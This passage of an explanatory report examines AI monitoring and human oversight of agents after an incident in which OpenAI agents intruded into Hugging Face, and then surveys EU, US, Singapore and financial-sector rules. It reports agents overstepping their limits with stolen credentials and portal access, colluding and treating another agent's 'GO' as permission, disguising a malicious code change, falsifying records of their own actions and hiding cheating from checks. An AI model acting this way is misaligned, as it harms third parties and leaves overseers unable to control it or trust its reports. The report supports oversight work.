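This is Hugging Face's own account, and the company detected the intrusion too late to keep the agents from reaching internal data and credentials. But it announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by examining activity on its own systems, without access to the agents' reasoning. This fits Simon Willison's view that logs of what agents do deserve more attention, although here a language model helped sort them.

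Some agents also recognised that the attack was wrong. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as permission and continued.

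These agents could often judge an action correctly and still take it. This is some support for using a separate monitor that only judges actions, even one built on the same model. The "GO" message is a reason for caution, because a monitor that reads the agents' messages could also mistake one agent's approval for a person's.

The agents developed checks on one another, including holds, vetoes and a way to sign messages so others could verify the sender. They used these mostly to avoid disrupting each other's work. The agents were much like Hurwicz's circle of guards who have agreed to split the treasure, because they all watched one another and this helped the group do what it should not have been doing.

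### When AI analysts investigated the attack

The investigation was also a test of AI monitoring. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the 1,300 transcripts, which cost about $300 per transcript. Reading 20,000 agents' records as thoroughly would cost about $6 million, which a company could afford after a serious incident but probably not routinely.

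Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

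The analysts' habit of adopting the reviewed agent's viewpoint could distort their reports. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had described the change as something harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the behaviour, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second review was less accurate than the first, which can easily happen when both reviewers run on the same model.

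The investigators also could not rule out that the analysts had deceived them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents cooperating might have made it more inclined to cooperate with those agents. The investigators noticed no specific lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed them.

Some of the records were also false, and a monitor that relies on a false record can reach the wrong verdict even if its reasoning is sound. The analysts found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some falsified records, including one from the agent that started the main July board. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the falsification attempts it observed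 affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings, unless the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators.

To check some of the work, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. The results suggested that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more dependable than their findings about what the agents wanted. An AI classifier found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in altering their own records, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

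OpenAI gave the investigators unusual access, but it chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators did not examine the training incidents in May or assess how OpenAI responded to its alerts. Outsiders have checked much of what is public about the agents' behaviour, but the account of OpenAI's failed monitoring and response comes mostly from OpenAI.

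### Late discovery and longer sequences

Another incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and at least another ten days before the government did. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because the second depended on people deciding whom to tell and when. Both delays affected the portal's owner in the same way, since it could not check for damage or close the route until someone told it.

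OpenAI has also changed what it monitors in response to an agent's behaviour. It suspended a model designed for long tasks, and later restored access with a system that monitors sequences of actions. Checks that consider each action separately can miss what such a system would detect. The Hugging Face agents, for example, took many steps that looked harmless by themselves, such as creating a folder, and only the sequence showed that they were sending messages.

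Monitoring a sequence, however, creates a timing problem. After the first few steps, the monitor may have too little evidence to justify a block. By the time the pattern is clear, the agent may already have done something irreversible. The monitor therefore works best with a fixed rule that delays irreversible actions until the monitor has reviewed the steps leading up to them. OpenAI's decision to restore the model shows that the company was satisfied with the new monitoring, but not how many bad sequences the monitoring would miss.

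### Why successful monitoring is hard to see

These cases are a poor guide to how often monitors succeed, because failures are more likely to become public. An attack on another company is hard to keep secret, and Hugging Face had published its disclosure before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An action that a monitor blocks usually harms nobody outside the company, so there is little pressure to report it. Companies tend to report such cases when they want people to hear about them, as with auto mode preventing a mass shutdown, or when the case led to a visible change, as with OpenAI's pause in September.

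Suppose one company's monitor stops 99 of the 100 serious attacks its agents attempt, while another company's monitor misses the only attack its agents attempt. Each company has one public incident, despite the monitors' very different catch rates. Comparing the monitors would require knowing how many attacks the agents attempted, including any that went unnoticed.

The published cases also come disproportionately from tests and training, where companies may remove safeguards or give agents unusually large budgets. Both were true of the Hugging Face agents, whose tasks may also have been impossible. Their behaviour is strong evidence that such an attack can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often an ordinary customer's agent would try one.

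Near misses would be more informative, particularly correct alerts that people decided to ignore. The 27 June alert became public only because an attack followed. If the agents had given up that week, OpenAI's response to alerts would have failed in the same way, but probably nobody outside the company would have known.

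## What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight for AI. It requires companies to design certain AI systems so that "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, can oversee them effectively while they run. A company therefore could not comply by having one AI system watch another with no person overseeing them. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so AI monitors can still play a large supporting role.

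### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education, employment and the courts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Article 14, while one that writes ordinary business software would not. Many cases are less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not settle the classification of nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

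The duties for high-risk systems are not in force yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A major reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Those standards probably won't settle how good a monitor has to be. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the guidance on accuracy describes ways to measure it but doesn't set the minimum a system must meet to be sold.

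### What an AI monitor could do under Article 14

Article 14 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | How an AI monitor could help | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | Read every action and flag unusual ones | Learn what the agent and the monitor tend to get wrong |
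| Stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on the system | Very little | Keep questioning both systems |
| Interpret its output correctly | Summarise a long execution path | Check the summary against the record |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Recommend a decision, or block an action for the time being | Make or change the decision |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Trigger the stop within seconds | Decide what counts as safe and when to restart |

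The monitor helps most with spotting anomalies. But it could make over-reliance worse, since a reviewer who knows the monitor has cleared an action has one more reason not to look at it.

Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and agreement between two models would not count. Lawmakers did not extend this requirement to other high-risk systems, which suggests they did not expect a person to check every output from those systems.

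The Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, which uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers don't have to carry out the measures a provider specifies, because the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight.

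This reading seems too generous to deployers. Article 26 lets them decide how to organise their own resources to implement the provider's oversight measures, which makes little sense unless they must implement those measures. But if the provider's instructions are vague, the deployer still has little to implement. The provider may be unable to write better instructions because it often builds on another company's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough for hands-on oversight of agents.

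### Why stop buttons and rollback may fail

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14's stop button will work for agents. Someone must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic shutdown, and agents in new situations will often cause events nobody specified. Rolling back an agent's work requires an earlier safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

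The first objection applies mainly to triggers that work as fixed rules. A person can press a button for a reason nobody wrote down, and an AI monitor could stop an agent based on a broad instruction. Either would have to recognise the problem and treat it as serious, which OpenAI's staff did not do when they received an alert in June 2026.

The second objection is harder to answer, since a monitor can't take back an email once it has been sent. Stopping an agent can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases, and it deletes each batch from the old one before writing it to the new one. If it is stopped between those two steps, the batch is lost. Databases can avoid this by completing a group of changes either fully or not at all. An agent that works across several companies' websites can't rely on that, so someone has to work out the safe stopping points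 beforehand.

### Why methods for managing people fit agents poorly

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on economics and law, which both dealt with delegation long before they dealt with AI. Economists study the principal-agent problem, in which a principal depends on an agent who knows more and may want something different. For example, a house owner wants the highest price, while the estate agent may prefer a quick sale. Agency law is the set of judge-made rules for people who act on behalf of others, under which an agent is subject to the principal's control and owes the principal loyalty.

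In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are off limits, how often the agent should report, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Agency law has default rules for filling these gaps, such as a duty to tell the principal about facts that matter.

The usual remedies for a principal's problems are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. With people, they support one another. Suppose an employee could gain *g* by cheating, would lose *L* if caught, and has a probability *q* of being checked. If checks always reveal cheating, it doesn't pay when

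*q* × *L* > *g*

If padding an expense claim gains an employee $100 and dismissal would cost them $20,000, checking 1% of claims is enough to deter this, because the expected loss is $200. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose. Checking 1% of its actions finds about 1% of the bad ones and may not deter any of the rest. Developers can penalise bad behaviour during training, but that doesn't guarantee an agent will behave well when it expects a check. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to hide their cheating when they expected a check.

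Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail for agents that make decisions people can't interpret and that work at unprecedented speed and scale. An AI monitor helps with speed and scale but less with interpretation, and the company then depends on the monitor's judgement as well as the agent's. Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make their activities visible and to settle who is liable for harm.

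### Official calls for real-time monitoring

Most of the official EU and US texts stop short of demanding real-time monitoring of AI agents, although the German technology magazine t3n (2026) reported in November 2026 that EU and US authorities were demanding it. t3n also reported that common software for building agents did not reliably supply the data needed for such monitoring.

The closest American equivalent is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which a standards agency (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and a cybersecurity agency (CISA) published in October 2026. Its ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that use such agents may apply them too. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order directed agencies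 to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover existing agents as well as future ones.

The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, actions caused by prompt injection do not qualify, because an adversary instructed them. A monitor in daily use has to catch both kinds of action, so a company could follow this guidance closely and still be unprepared for prompt injection.

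NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using both ordinary programs and real-time monitors to watch an agent's reasoning and outputs, its harness, the computer it runs on and its network traffic. They say agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. They also recommend that operators plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not be. A fake password could serve as one, because any attempt to use it is an unambiguous warning.

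The agencies also advise operators to attack their own monitors in tests, and to assume that the text a monitor reads may contain something designed to defeat it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Such a policy could have covered the fault that left some of OpenAI's Codex traffic unread.

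After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's family should cross-check them. This advice is sensible after the Hugging Face investigation, although following it would only reduce shared errors, not remove them.

Before restarting, operators should check that their new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying its records, as OpenAI did with the July attack. The agencies also ask companies to voluntarily report near misses, which could include correct alerts that staff ignored.

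Parnes (2026), who works for a security vendor, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves the victims of such agents exposed. The guidance does tell operators to notify affected organisations and share timelines with them. But the criticism is partly fair because operators can warn victims only after noticing something themselves, and Hugging Face had to find the July intrusion for itself.

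None of these practices specifies how many bad actions a monitor may miss, and official research suggests that the field is not ready for such a number. NIST's (2026) report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a literature review, lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a later workshop with more than 400 participants, where experts warned that ordinary security monitoring may not capture unauthorised actions by agents. They recommended recording activity at the level of the agent's reasoning. That would help now, but OpenAI's results suggest it may help less with newer models.

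Europe has less law and guidance on this. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues think this could require real-time monitoring, but only if the instructions call for it. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, treats loss of control as a risk that developers must manage. The code mentions tools for monitoring incidents but doesn't require anyone to use them.

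*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that the EU needs a real-time monitoring strategy. This is advice from a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, and not an EU requirement. *Wer KI-Agenten einsetzt, muss ihr Handeln gegenüber der Aufsicht belegen können* (Ladner, 2026) describes a paper by international data protection authorities under which inspectors would check for a unique machine identity for each agent. Such identities would help a company trace an action to the agent responsible. This is harder with shared credentials, which the OpenAI agents used to write to the package store.

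Singapore's guidance is clearer about the role of AI monitors. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, nine months before the American practices, which the National Law Review calls the first government effort of this kind. The framework is also voluntary. It advises companies to limit what agents can access and to set checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. For continuous monitoring, it suggests alerts at fixed thresholds, statistical detection of unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents.

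Under the framework, people remain responsible even when they use these monitors. It asks organisations to divide duties clearly among decision makers, product teams, security staff and users. It also warns that reviewers may come to trust an agent too readily, and advises companies to check regularly whether their human oversight works. This advice is more useful than only requiring a reviewer, because it calls for measuring how effective the reviewer is.

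### Named supervisors in finance

Financial regulators have more experience with automated systems that act faster than people can. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function independent of that trader must do this. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

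Programs check prices and volumes against fixed limits, and the trader in charge receives the alerts and answers for the algorithm but does not approve each order. This is a good model for human oversight at machine speed because it gives a particular person a job that a person can do. It works partly because a trading order has only a few standard fields, so fixed limits catch many mistakes. A shell command can do almost anything, so the supervisor of a coding agent would depend much more on an AI monitor's judgement.

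Such controls failed in 2012 at the American broker Knight Capital. Faulty software sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading opened that day. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. The regulator held the firm responsible for having inadequate controls, regardless of whether the software could be blamed.

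### Who answers for a failed monitor

Nobody can sue or dismiss an AI monitor, so a person or company has to be responsible for what it misses. Contracts can shift that responsibility to unexpected parties. Since 4 November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make telephone calls for users in the United States. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* reports that the terms of use make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible. The user presumably knows much less than xAI about how the bot works and what checks it has.

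European law limits this kind of shift. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its ordinary duties for providers and deployers apply. *KI-Agenten einsetzen* notes that under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, a company remains responsible for the personal data it handles whichever agent platform it uses. The company might recover money from the supplier of a bad monitor, but it could not transfer its duty to that supplier.

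In an American negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. One missed action does not prove this, because every monitor misses some. A company would find it harder to defend running a dangerous test without its monitor or ignoring a correct alert. The National Law Review predicts that the voluntary practices from October will become the benchmark for what is reasonable. If courts agree, a company that never tested its monitors would have to explain why.

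The company that sold the monitor may also be liable. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People who suffer certain kinds of harm can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. They would still have to show that the monitor was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This may be difficult with agents, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, its tools and its settings, each the responsibility of a different company. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

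### Auditing the monitor

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that independent outside auditors assess an organisation's monitoring and incident detection, because a company that relies on a monitor has an interest in believing that it works. An auditor could measure how much of the agents' traffic the monitor reads, inspect a random sample of the actions it cleared, and test whether it catches known bad actions.

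Such a test needs a fair number of examples. If a monitor's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent bad actions is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the auditor needs the monitor to catch every one of at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 59

examples. For a miss rate below 1%, the number is 299. Anthropic's 52 real examples would have been too few for even the weaker claim, had its classifier caught them all. The examples must also resemble what agents really do, and the result may no longer hold once the company changes the monitor or the agent.

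The law requires little outside assessment so far. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers mostly assess their own compliance with the AI Act, which requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it does not itself require an audit. A developer could comply by describing a very modest arrangement, though customers and insurers could at least compare it with other developers' arrangements.

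### When human oversight is only nominal

One objection to all these duties is that people cannot keep up with the agents. Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and reverse what it does. Computer Weekly's *Was sagt der Datenschutz zu KI-Agenten?* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has also warned that agents' complex decisions could make it hard for users to understand why an agent took a particular action for them. If a named supervisor cannot understand or influence the system, their role is mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong.

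The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score, as the German company SCHUFA does, already counted as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score, even though the lender formally made the final decision. By the same reasoning, a company could not avoid the restriction by adding an employee who nearly always accepts the system's answer. Approval by an AI monitor would not avoid it either, because that approval is also automated.

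This protects people who apply for loans or jobs, but it would not cover an agent that deletes a company's database. For other uses, regulators could ask for evidence that the human overseer makes a difference, such as how often reviewers overrule the system and how many planted bad cases they catch. By that measure, approving commands one at a time looks like oversight almost in name only, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

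Regulators could also reserve human judgement for decisions that people have time to make. As The Vanguard USA reports, the American guidance advises organisations to start or resume training, tests or deployments only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Leaders can take days over that decision and consult people who disagree. But "senior leadership" is a group, so it may be unclear which person is responsible for the decision. The European trading rules avoid this by putting a specific trader in charge of each algorithm.
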